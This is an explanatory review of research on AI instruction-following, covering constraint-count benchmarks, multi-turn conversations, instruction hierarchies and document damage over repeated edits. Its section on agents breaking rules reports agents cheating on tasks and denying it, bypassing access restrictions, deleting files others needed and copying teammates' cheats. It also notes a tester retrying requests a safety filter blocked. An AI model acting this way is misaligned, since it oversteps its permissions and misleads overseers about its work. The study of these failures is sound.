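The two GPT-4 scores differ because they measure different things. If a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *n* with probability *p*ⁿ, as with the steps of a long calculation. At 98% per constraint, it meets all of ten constraints 82% of the time and all of fifty only 36%. It could miss only about one constraint in 475 if it were to meet all fifty 90% of the time.

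Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested this formula with up to ten constraints in *When Instructions Multiply*. When they multiplied the success rates of constraints tested one at a time, the prediction for ten was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they instead used each constraint's success rate alongside nine others, it was off by 2 points. Constraints therefore fail almost independently, but each becomes harder to meet as more are added. In a coding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines within a length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% when there were five others.

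*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) also found that failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07 between pairs of constraints. The study tested 15 models on up to 12 constraints at a time. With eight constraints, the models met 41% of them on average and met all eight in 5.7% of answers. A model with a 41% chance of meeting each constraint would meet all eight only 0.08% of the time, so success rates evidently varied widely, and a few strong models probably account for most of the complete successes. GPT-5.5 met every constraint at least half the time when given up to six. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half by the third constraint. Many of the constraints were hard on their own, such as writing a sentence that correctly states its own word count, and models met a single constraint only 71% of the time.

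### A report with 500 keywords

Required keywords are much easier, so a test can use far more of them. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, July 2025) describes IFScale, a test in which a model has to write a business report that includes every word on a list. The lists draw on 500 words from annual reports that companies file with the US financial regulator. They ranged from 10 to 500 words, in steps of ten, and each of 20 models wrote five reports for each list length. A program then searched the reports for the exact words.

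| Model | 10 keywords | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3 (high effort) | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Grok 3 | 100% | 98.8% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three ways accuracy declines as the number of keywords grows. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 keywords or more, then fell steeply. GPT-4.1 declined roughly in a straight line. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost most of its accuracy early and then levelled off.

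All these figures are shares of keywords, not of reports that include every keyword. With 250 keywords, o3 missed five or six on average. If the misses were independent, it would include all 250 in 0.4% of its reports.

Models tended to miss words near the end of the list. To measure this, Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate for the last third of the list by the rate for the first third. The ratio was low for short lists, but it is unreliable there because a strong model might miss only one or two words. It peaked at around 150 to 200 keywords and mostly fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 above 300, where struggling models missed words throughout the list.

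When models missed a keyword, they either left it out or altered it, for example by writing "strategic" instead of "strategy". Omissions became much more common as the lists grew. At 500 keywords, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for each one it altered, and o3 left out about six.

A language model judged that most of the reports remained coherent, but those of o3 and o4-mini deteriorated. With 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword. The test results therefore also depend on the length of the report.

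### The 2026 rerun

Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports a May 2026 rerun of IFScale. Arize sells software for monitoring AI applications, so this is a vendor's own test. Arize first repeated the original experiment with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were within 3 percentage points of the originals for short lists of keywords and within about 10 points for lists of 500.

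Newer models could include all 500 keywords, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the keywords in lists of up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000. With longer lists, it sometimes stopped partway and output an apology. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000, but with longer lists it often used up its output limit on reasoning and produced little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the keywords in a list of 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit keywords at around 750 and missed nearly half of them in a list of 2,000.

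Arize concludes that the limit rose about tenfold in a year, from 200 or 300 keywords to around 2,000. This is a rough average, as the increase was about threefold for DeepSeek and twentyfold for GPT-5.5. The samples were also small, with 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek spread over many list lengths. For Claude, Arize removed words that a moderation tool flagged as dangerous and retried many requests that the model's safety filter had blocked, so the results cover only the reports that got through. But the improvement is hard to doubt, because the older models missed a third to a half of the 500 keywords in the same test.

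Nobody else seems to have published a rerun of the keyword test with the newer models. Goldstein and colleagues provide some indirect support. Their test, LIFT-Bench, asks for a document with a given outline and up to 80 constraints on particular sections, and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules and used a program to check the answers. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one. These results are compatible, because a model that meets 96% of its constraints would meet all of 80 only about 4% of the time.

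### What keyword lists leave out

A keyword can go anywhere in the report, but many real instructions apply to only one part of an answer. In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) examined 606 software-project prompts that specified an output format, and 68% had at least one requirement nested inside another. For example, a prompt might ask for a news brief with a headline and three bullet points, then limit the headline to 60 characters and each point to 15 words.

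The test has 600 prompts with up to three levels of nesting. For each constraint, a program finds the relevant part of the answer and checks whether it meets the constraint. The table gives the share of answers that met every constraint.

| Model | No nesting | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
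| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

Nesting may not cause the whole decline. Mao and Chen's example without nesting has one constraint, while their example with three levels has about six, so models probably fail the deeper prompts more often partly because those prompts contain more constraints. Some of the prompts are also odd. One requires a riddle about the word "key" written as structured data, with a list of three sources inside a field for the target audience.

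LIFT-Bench gives nearly the opposite result. GPT-5.5 scored 96% when the constraints applied to particular sections and 71% when they applied to the whole document, even though the whole-document prompts had far fewer constraints. Claude Fable 5 fell from 88% to 65%. One possible reason is that the prompts listed section constraints as bullet points under the section's name but put whole-document constraints in running text. Constraints on one part of an answer are therefore not always hard to follow, but they may be harder when the model has to work through several layers of structure to see where each one applies.

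Keyword tests also can't check requirements that take judgment, such as whether a paragraph explains why a tournament matters, so LIFT-Bench uses another language model to judge them. Goldstein and colleagues compared this judge with human annotators on 305 cases, and it accepted 45 of the 78 that people had marked as failures. Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o was also too lenient, even on constraints that a program could check. For prompts with ten constraints, GPT-4o accepted 65.7% of the answers as complete, while the program accepted 21.3%. Scores for requirements that take judgment are therefore probably too high.

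### Why models drop instructions

One explanation is that instructions compete for attention. Whenever a model produces a token, each attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens it can read, so a longer list may leave less for each item. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a series of updates to several values and had to report the latest version of each. With the length of the text held constant, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two values to below 5% with 46. This result is consistent with competition for attention but does not show that attention is the cause.

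In Kutomanov's own experiment, all the instructions were equally simple. GPT-4o mini had to replace certain words in a meaningless text with others. It could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only about half as many when every word needed replacing. The difficulty thus depends on both the number of rules and how often they apply.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes the failures to interference between instructions, whereas Vasileva found almost no pairs of instructions that made each other harder to follow. The difference may come from how the instructions were chosen. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* combined 24 instructions at random. Vasileva's software rejected combinations that could not be satisfied together, which at 12 constraints meant rejecting about 98% of all combinations. This probably removed many of the pairs most likely to interfere.

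The evidence about position is stronger, because researchers can move or repeat an instruction and see what changes. In one test described by Kutomanov, models received constraints at different points in a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the constraints at the end raised the share that the models met by 22 percentage points on average. The models could evidently follow many of these constraints but failed to apply them when they appeared only earlier in the conversation. Order matters much less in a short list. Vasileva shuffled up to 12 constraints and found almost no relation between a constraint's position and whether it was met. Models also don't always do worse on later items. Given a list of required words, Llama 3 8B included the later words more often than the earlier ones.

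A third explanation is that models often finish without checking the answer. A model cannot change a token it has already written, so it has to draft the answer in its reasoning to get an exact word count right. Reasoning models generally did better on IFScale, and Harada and colleagues observed DeepSeek-R1 going through the constraints one by one before answering. Comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning are less clear. At 500 keywords, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4's score from 44.6% to 52.1% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 42.9% to 39.9%. Both differences could easily be chance, because scores varied widely among the five reports.

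In Vasileva's tests, telling models to plan before writing did not help, and having them correct a finished answer, or taking the best of five attempts, let them handle only one or two more constraints. Self-correction may help so little because models don't revise an answer they have wrongly judged correct. Giving the instructions in stages may work better. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of programming tasks, most advanced models met all their instructions less than half the time when there were three or more. They consistently did better when the instructions came over several turns instead of all at once.

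## Instructions that conflict with habit, wording or the task

A model can also fail when it has only one or two instructions to follow. It may follow a request in one wording but not in another, or fall back on a format it learned in training. In a long conversation, it may build on an early guess and ignore what the user says later. Agents sometimes break a rule because following it would stop them from finishing the task.

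### The same request in other words

GPT-5 meets every constraint in 95.9% of IFEval's prompts. To test how well such scores hold up when prompts change slightly, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, added nine variants, which they call cousin prompts, to each of the 541 prompts. One original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. Three variants reword the request, and three change the requirement, for example to "around 450 words". The other three add a harmless instruction that does not affect the marking, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs.

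The measure reliable@*k* counts a family of *k* prompts as a success only if the model passes all of them. Suppose two models each answer ten families of ten prompts, and each gets 90 of the 100 right. One model's failures are all in the same family, so its reliable@10 is 90%. The other fails one prompt in every family, so its reliable@10 is zero.

GPT-5's reliable@10 was 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3% from its IFEval score and the smallest drop among the 46 models. The largest was 61.8%, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

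These drops come partly from giving a model ten chances to fail, so they overstate the effect of rewording a request. A model that passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures were concentrated in certain families. Most models handled rewording well but had more trouble with extra instructions and changed requirements. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, raising a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many answers fail, although any answer that met the old limit would also meet the new one.

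Asking the model how confident it is does not help much. When Qwen3-8B rated its chance of following a prompt from 0 to 9, its ratings were hardly better than random. A classifier that read the model's internal state before the model began to answer did noticeably better, but not well enough to rely on. Generating several answers and having a program choose one that passes works better, but only for constraints a program can check. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B, the most reliable open model in the study.

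### Instructions that go against training

During instruction tuning, a model learns from answers that are correct, tidy and easy to read. These answers usually present recommendations as a list, for example, so training makes a bullet point more likely wherever a list could begin. A model told to avoid bullet points has to overcome that tendency at every such place, because a single one breaks the instruction.

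In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) call this tendency cognitive inertia. They tested for it with 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that reverse common features of training data. The table gives the English scores of three models from 2025.

| What the prompt involves | o3 (high effort) | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A multiple-choice question with no correct option | 57% | 30% | 52% |
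| Deliberate mistakes, such as one typo in the first sentence and two in the second | 88% | 84% | 45% |
| Code without comments | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| An unusual format, such as ten tips without a list or separate paragraphs | 68% | 47% | 45% |
| Deliberately wrong answers, such as getting only five of ten easy questions right | 79% | 90% | 31% |
| An easy question that resembles a standard problem | 71% | 62% | 52% |
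| A message that changes its own instructions partway through | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Answering only from a passage that contains a false statement | 82% | 85% | 64% |

The easy questions include details that suggest a familiar calculation. One gives the speeds of two people who run the whole length of a 400-metre path, then asks how far each ran.

Cognitive inertia does not explain all of these results. Good training examples of code usually have comments, yet GPT-4.1 had little trouble leaving them out. When Claude Opus 4 was told to put three typos in a sentence, it made four, which looks more like miscounting than habit. Zhang and colleagues inferred their explanation from how people write training examples and did not test it by changing the training data.

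The questions with no correct option also measure whether a model follows the implied instruction to choose one. In one question, a full cup weighs 150 grams, and it weighs 100 grams after someone pours out two-thirds of the water. The empty cup must weigh 75 grams, but the options are 25, 35, 45 and 55. Claude Opus 4 worked out 75 and then chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value". It followed the implied instruction, but it should have pointed out the mistake.

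The models can probably follow most of the instructions they fail on. When Zhang and colleagues took the best of 32 answers to each question, four of the five models they tested scored close to 90% or higher. This is a generous standard, but the scores suggest that the models can produce the required answers, though not consistently.

### Instructions spread over a conversation

People often explain what they want a little at a time. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into parts and had a language model play a user who revealed at most one part per turn. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. Until the user mentions the melting, the answer seems to be three hours, but Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour after melting and needs five hours.

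Scores fell by 39% on average across 15 models and six kinds of task when the models received their instructions in parts over several messages. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote 93.0% of database queries correctly when it received complete instructions and 46.0% when it received them in parts. The models kept 95% of their original scores when they received all the parts in a single message, so splitting the instructions had not removed much information.

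Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times. A model's best runs were only 16% worse than when it received complete instructions, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models often answered too early, made assumptions about the missing details, and then built on that answer instead of starting again. A mistake in the context window makes later mistakes more likely, as with the running totals that Sinha and colleagues studied.

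Repeating the instructions recovers some of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% when it received the instructions one part at a time, 76.6% when a final message then restated them all, and 90.9% when the first message contained them all. A user whose conversation has gone wrong is therefore probably better off starting a new one with all the instructions in a single message.

The simulated users are not typical of real ones, but Laban and Hayashi think real conversations would go worse, because the simulated users had always given the model all the necessary information by the end. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models fail because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. The small loss in the best runs supports this.

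Training can close most of the gap, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a model's own behaviour with the complete instruction to teach it how to respond when the same information arrives over several turns. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their performance on complete instructions. The paper notes that frontier models still have the gap, but it did not test the training on them.

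### Standing rules for coding agents

A coding agent takes instructions from several places. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the company that deploys the model. The user adds requests, and files in the project may contain rules for anyone who works on it. Many of these instructions apply throughout a job.

In *OCTOBENCH*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents follow such rules in 217 programming tasks, with an average of 33 yes-or-no checks per task. The checks cover the agent's actions as well as its final code, since an agent can break a rule while writing a program that works. Three language models judged the results.

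The eight models passed between 80% and 86% of the checks, but they passed every check in only 10% to 28% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both measures. It passed 85.6% of the checks, and if its failures had been independent, it would have completed about 0.6% of the tasks without a violation instead of 28%. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

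Most models, though not Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded less often as the number of turns grew. Forgetting could explain this trend, but tasks that take more turns may also be harder. A more direct test was to tell a model which checks it had failed and let it try again. On tasks chosen for this test, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of complete success rose from 38.4% to 45.6%, and ChatGLM-4.6's from 21.4% to 38.2%. Reminders corrected some failures, but both models still broke at least one rule in more than half of the tasks.

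### Which instruction should win

When instructions conflict, models are usually meant to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the source with more authority wins. The developer's own safety rules come first, followed by the system prompt, then the user, and finally any text the model finds in files or on web pages. The company that deploys a model is responsible for the model's behavior, so it needs to set limits that users cannot remove. If a bank's system prompt forbids disclosing other customers' balances, the rule should hold however a user phrases the request. Web pages come last because anyone can write one. If a model obeyed every instruction it read there, a stranger could take control of it by planting a sentence on a page.

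Models can still use judgment in applying the hierarchy. A request for short answers in the system prompt may be a default rather than a limit, in which case a user who wants a long explanation should get one. A project's rule file also has more authority than an ordinary web page, because the project's owners wrote it for agents to follow. An agent should normally obey it unless it conflicts with the user's instructions or the system prompt.

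Ding and colleagues excluded contradictions from their main test, but they wrote 32 more tasks with one conflict each. Agents followed the system prompt over the project file in 61% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, and the user over the project file in 67% to 96%. They were much less consistent when the user contradicted the system prompt. Gemini 3 Pro followed the system prompt 60% of the time, and Doubao-Seed-1.8 followed it 36% of the time. Some of these conflicts were about safety and others only about style, such as the use of emoji, so following the user was not always a mistake.

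### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering usually helps models follow explicit instructions. Dong and colleagues found that more reasoning generally raised reliable@10, especially for GPT-5-mini, but lowered Qwen3-32B's score.

On the English questions in *Inverse IFEval*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% and the version without reasoning scored 40.3%. The difference was largest on questions that asked for deliberately wrong answers (58.4% against 21.9%) or unusual formats (57.9% against 21.7%), which require a model to depart from its default response.

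On multiple-choice questions with no correct option, however, the reasoning version did much worse, scoring 5.9% against 34.8%. The same reversal appeared on the Chinese questions and with a smaller pair of Qwen3 models. This may be because developers train reasoning models on problems that always have an answer, so the models learn to always give one. The two versions were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

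Reasoning can help a model apply an instruction it has received, but it cannot supply information the user has not given yet. When instructions arrived in parts, the two reasoning models that Laban and Hayashi tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

### Breaking a rule to finish the task

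An agent may also break a clear rule in its context window because the rule makes its task harder. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises. When the prompt did not mention cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time, for example by looking up a published solution, though this was not necessarily disobedience. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate by about three-quarters, to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and a prompt against cheating made four models cheat more.

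How often agents cheat varies greatly between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 it was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Besides disobedience to explicit instructions, the test counts actions that defeat the purpose of the task or cross a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Such large differences between models, even from one company, suggest that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model.

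Similar behaviour occurs outside artificial tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude got around access restrictions or submitted a form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

After more serious incidents during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified failures in the company's own security and two faults in the models. The models were willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and they engaged in motivated reasoning, which means arguing toward a conclusion because it is convenient. An agent that reasons this way can state a rule correctly and then find a reason it does not apply.

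A tester can distinguish forgetting a rule from disregarding it by varying how much the rule hinders the task. A model that has lost track of the rule should break it about as often whether or not it hinders the task, while a model that disregards the rule should break it mainly when it prevents the model from finishing. Asking the model afterwards is less reliable. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it.

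If a model forgets an instruction, the user can repeat it, or a program can check the answer and ask for a correction. But a reminder gives no new information to an agent that knows a rule and disregards it. Checking only the final result can even encourage cheating, because a forbidden shortcut may be the easiest way to pass. Developers can instead train models by rewarding an honest report of failure more than a success that breaks the rules. The people who deploy an agent can withhold the permissions it would need to break an important rule, and monitor its actions as well as its output.

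When agents work together, rejecting a cheat may not be enough to stop others from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A system that catches a cheat should therefore also remove it from the record other agents can read.

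## Editing without damaging the rest

When people ask a model to change one paragraph, they also want it to leave everything else alone, though they rarely say so. A model can make the requested change correctly and still damage the rest of the document, for example by dropping a footnote three pages later. The user will probably check only the edited paragraph and miss the error.

### Rewriting the text or changing part of it

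A model can edit a document by writing out the whole text again with the change included, as a chatbot does when someone pastes in a letter and asks for a corrected version. Or it can specify the passage to change and the new wording, and software makes the replacement.

In a full rewrite, the model has to reproduce every token that should stay the same, and it can get any of them wrong. As in a long calculation, small error rates add up. A model that alters one token in 100,000 by mistake has a 63% chance of making at least one unwanted change across 20 rewrites of a 5,000-token document. Longer documents also require more output. As *LEDGER* (2026) notes, regenerating a document means producing all of it as output, so correcting one word in a 100,000-token document would take about 100,000 tokens.

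A full rewrite can also erase someone else's work. *RevGuard* (2026) describes an agent that reads a file, works on it and then writes the full contents back. If a co-author has revised another section in the meantime, the agent overwrites that revision. The file still compiles and contains the requested change, so nothing signals an error.

Coding agents usually make targeted changes rather than rewriting the whole file. Finisky's *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* explains that the tool takes two pieces of text, finds the first in the file and replaces it with the second. Text outside the replaced passage stays intact because the model never writes it. The edit can still go wrong. Models sometimes copy line numbers into the new text or produce curly quotation marks that were not in the file, and another program may change the file while the user is deciding whether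 to approve the edit.

A targeted change can also be too narrow. If a model deletes section 3 of a contract, an unchanged reference to section 5 may now point to the wrong place. An agent that can run commands on a computer can do far more harm than a bad replacement does. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted a year of lecture notes as well as the syllabus.

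For small corrections, targeted edits seem clearly better than broader rewrites. *PatchWrite* (2026) compared the two on scientific articles. Both repaired the fault, but readers preferred the targeted version in all 16 pairs when the facts had to stay the same. The test used only one model and very short articles.

### An edit and its reversal

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how damage builds up over a series of edits. Its test, DELEGATE-52, comes from Microsoft Research and has 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, including Python programs, recipes, crystallography and sheet music. Each environment contains a real document found online, five to ten possible edits, and related files that the edits do not require.

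Marking such edits is normally expensive because an expert has to write a correct version of each edited document. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by using edits that can be reversed. One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first splits the ledger into one file per expense category. In a new session, it receives those files and merges them into a single ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. If it left a payment out of every file, it cannot recover that payment in the second session. Other reversible edits to this ledger include converting the amounts to euros and changing the accounting format.

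A program written for each domain then compares the result with the original. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g costs nothing, but writing 800 g does. If *s* is the original document and *ŝ*ₙ is the document after *n* round trips, each made up of an edit and its reversal, the reconstruction score after *k* interactions is

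RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*ₖ/₂)

where sim is the program's similarity score. Laban and colleagues describe a score of 75% as the loss of a quarter of the document's content. This is only roughly right, because the programs give some parts of a document more weight than others.

Reversing an edit can also hide mistakes. A model that converts dollars to euros at the wrong rate, then converts them back at the same rate, would get full marks. So would a model that ignored both instructions and returned the ledger unchanged, which is why Laban and colleagues checked that the models had attempted the edits.

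In the main experiment, each of 19 models made ten round trips (20 interactions) per environment. The documents to edit were 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long and came with another 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of unneeded files. The models had no tools and wrote out the modified files in full. The last column of the table gives the share of runs with at least one large failure, meaning a round trip that lowered the score by 10 points or more.

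| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The top three models lost an average of 25%, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. A short test would have missed some of the differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

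Python was the exception. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions, and 17 of the 19 models met that standard for Python. In every other domain, fewer than half did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready for 11 of the 52 domains. Models also did relatively well on database schemas, molecules and chess, and worse on fiction, recipes and textile patterns. Developers can train models on code by running it to see whether it works, which may explain part of the gap, but the study did not test this.

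### A few large failures

GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip and had 71.5% left after ten. If it had lost 5.7% of what remained in every round trip, it would have finished with 0.943¹⁰, or 56%. The documents therefore did not degrade at a constant rate, although the average scores could be read that way.

Part of the explanation is that the failures are concentrated in certain documents and edits. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs had a large failure. If every round trip had carried the same risk, 1 − 0.861¹⁰, or 78%, of the runs would have had one after ten, but only 55% did. The riskiest cases evidently tend to fail early, and the rest fail much less often than average. Repetition may also contribute, because most environments have fewer than ten edits, so some edits are repeated, and an edit can't destroy the same content twice.

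Large failures account for 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss. Given its average loss of 28.5 points, this works out to a loss of about 42 points in each run that had any large failures, compared with only about 5 points per run from small errors. The model reproduced the document almost perfectly in many round trips, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. The stronger models had fewer large failures, and had them later, but were not noticeably better at avoiding small errors.

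This pattern makes the damage hard for users to predict. Several edits in a row without damage are weak evidence that the next one will go well, especially if it is a different kind of edit. Edits that restructure a whole document, such as splitting, merging or sorting items into categories, were harder than local changes. The ledger example involves all three.

Laban and colleagues also found that weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas frontier models mostly corrupted it, leaving elements in place but wrong. They counted the elements in each document, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, before and after a round trip. They attributed any fall in the count to deletion and the rest of the loss to corruption. Corruption is probably more dangerous, because a reader may notice that a ledger has become shorter but not that one amount in it has changed.

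When Laban and colleagues extended the series to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 kept losing content, though more slowly, and ended with a score of 58.7%. Image editing was far worse, and none of the nine image models they tested scored above 31% after 20 interactions.

### Longer documents, spare files and tools

Longer documents suffered more damage, and the difference grew with the number of edits. On 1,000-token documents, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% after one round trip and 91.4% after ten. On 10,000-token documents, it scored 90.1% and 59.9%. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered its score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten.

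The unneeded files had a similar delayed effect. For the ledger, these included a list of the organisation's accounts and its policy on reimbursing expenses. Removing such files raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 points, to 77.8%, after ten. Users can avoid this effect by giving the model only the files it has to edit.

Laban and colleagues gave four models a simple harness that let them read files, write files and run code. All four did worse with it, even though running code should help by letting a model move or alter text without retyping it.

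| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tasks edited by code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% | 10% |

One likely reason is that the models still wrote out many of the files themselves. They also made about eight to twelve tool calls per task, which meant reading two to five times as many tokens, and models tend to do worse with longer contexts. The two models that ran code more often also lost less, but four models are too few to establish a connection. The test also leaves out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Splitting a ledger by category, for example, requires deciding which category each payment belongs to.

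The programmer Simon Willison objected to this experiment in the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He pointed out that the harness could only read and write whole files, so using it was "just round-tripping with an extra step". Modern coding agents have commands that replace or insert a passage, although he acknowledged that the models could have made such edits by running Python.

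He is right that the experiment does not show how well a good editing tool would work. But a replacement command would help much less with splitting a ledger than with fixing a typing error, because splitting moves every entry, and the model would still have to retype each one in its new file. It needs a way to cut and paste. Another commenter on Hacker News asked for one after seeing comments disappear when Claude Code moved part of a function to a different file. A developer of coding tools doubted that replacement is any more accurate than rewriting, and someone else thought its main advantages were speed and cost. These are personal impressions, and a proper comparison would have to run DELEGATE-52 with each kind of tool.

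### How much the result says about ordinary use

DELEGATE-52 asks for an edit and its reversal ten times in a row so that the result can be marked. Few people work this way, but someone who makes 20 different edits to a report also gives the model 20 chances to damage it. A stronger objection is that the test's edits are unusually drastic. Most everyday requests change a sentence or a paragraph, and the test provides little evidence about those.

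The first round trip is the best guide to the risk of a single large edit. It consists of two edits, and 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs had a large failure in it. If both edits are equally risky, that is about 7% per edit. A user could go a long time without seeing a failure at that rate, but it is still high enough to matter if nobody checks the edits.

In May 2026, after the study had attracted much attention, Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with limited human checking between steps. Microsoft warns against treating the test's simple harness as typical of commercial products, and adds that the score does not measure whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user. Microsoft also says products can reduce the damage with repeated checks and tools designed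 for a particular kind of document. That is plausible, but the clarification gives no measurements of such a product, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

The study also had no human comparison. A person who had to retype a ledger 20 times would certainly make mistakes, but people edit by moving the entries and leaving the wording alone.

Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for models newer than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o scored only 14.7%, so the newest models may well do much better than those in the table. *DocOps* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in a different way, by having agents carry out operations on documents. GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the tasks at the easiest of four levels and 23.7% at the hardest, averaged over several harnesses. Results depended heavily on the harness. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with DELEGATE-52, but long series of dependent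 edits were evidently still difficult for a newer model with better tools.

### Fixing more than the bug

Another form of damage is over-editing, which means changing more of a text or program than the request requires, even though the result may work. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives the example of a Python function with a mistake in one line. Changing that line is enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Its version also passed all five tests.

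A programmer who receives such a repair has to read all 60 lines, because some may change behaviour that the tests do not cover. In another case, GPT-5.5 had to repair a function that wrote each measurement of processor use on its own line of a file. The repaired function instead wrote all the measurements as a single list. It passed the tests, but a program that reads the file line by line could stop working.

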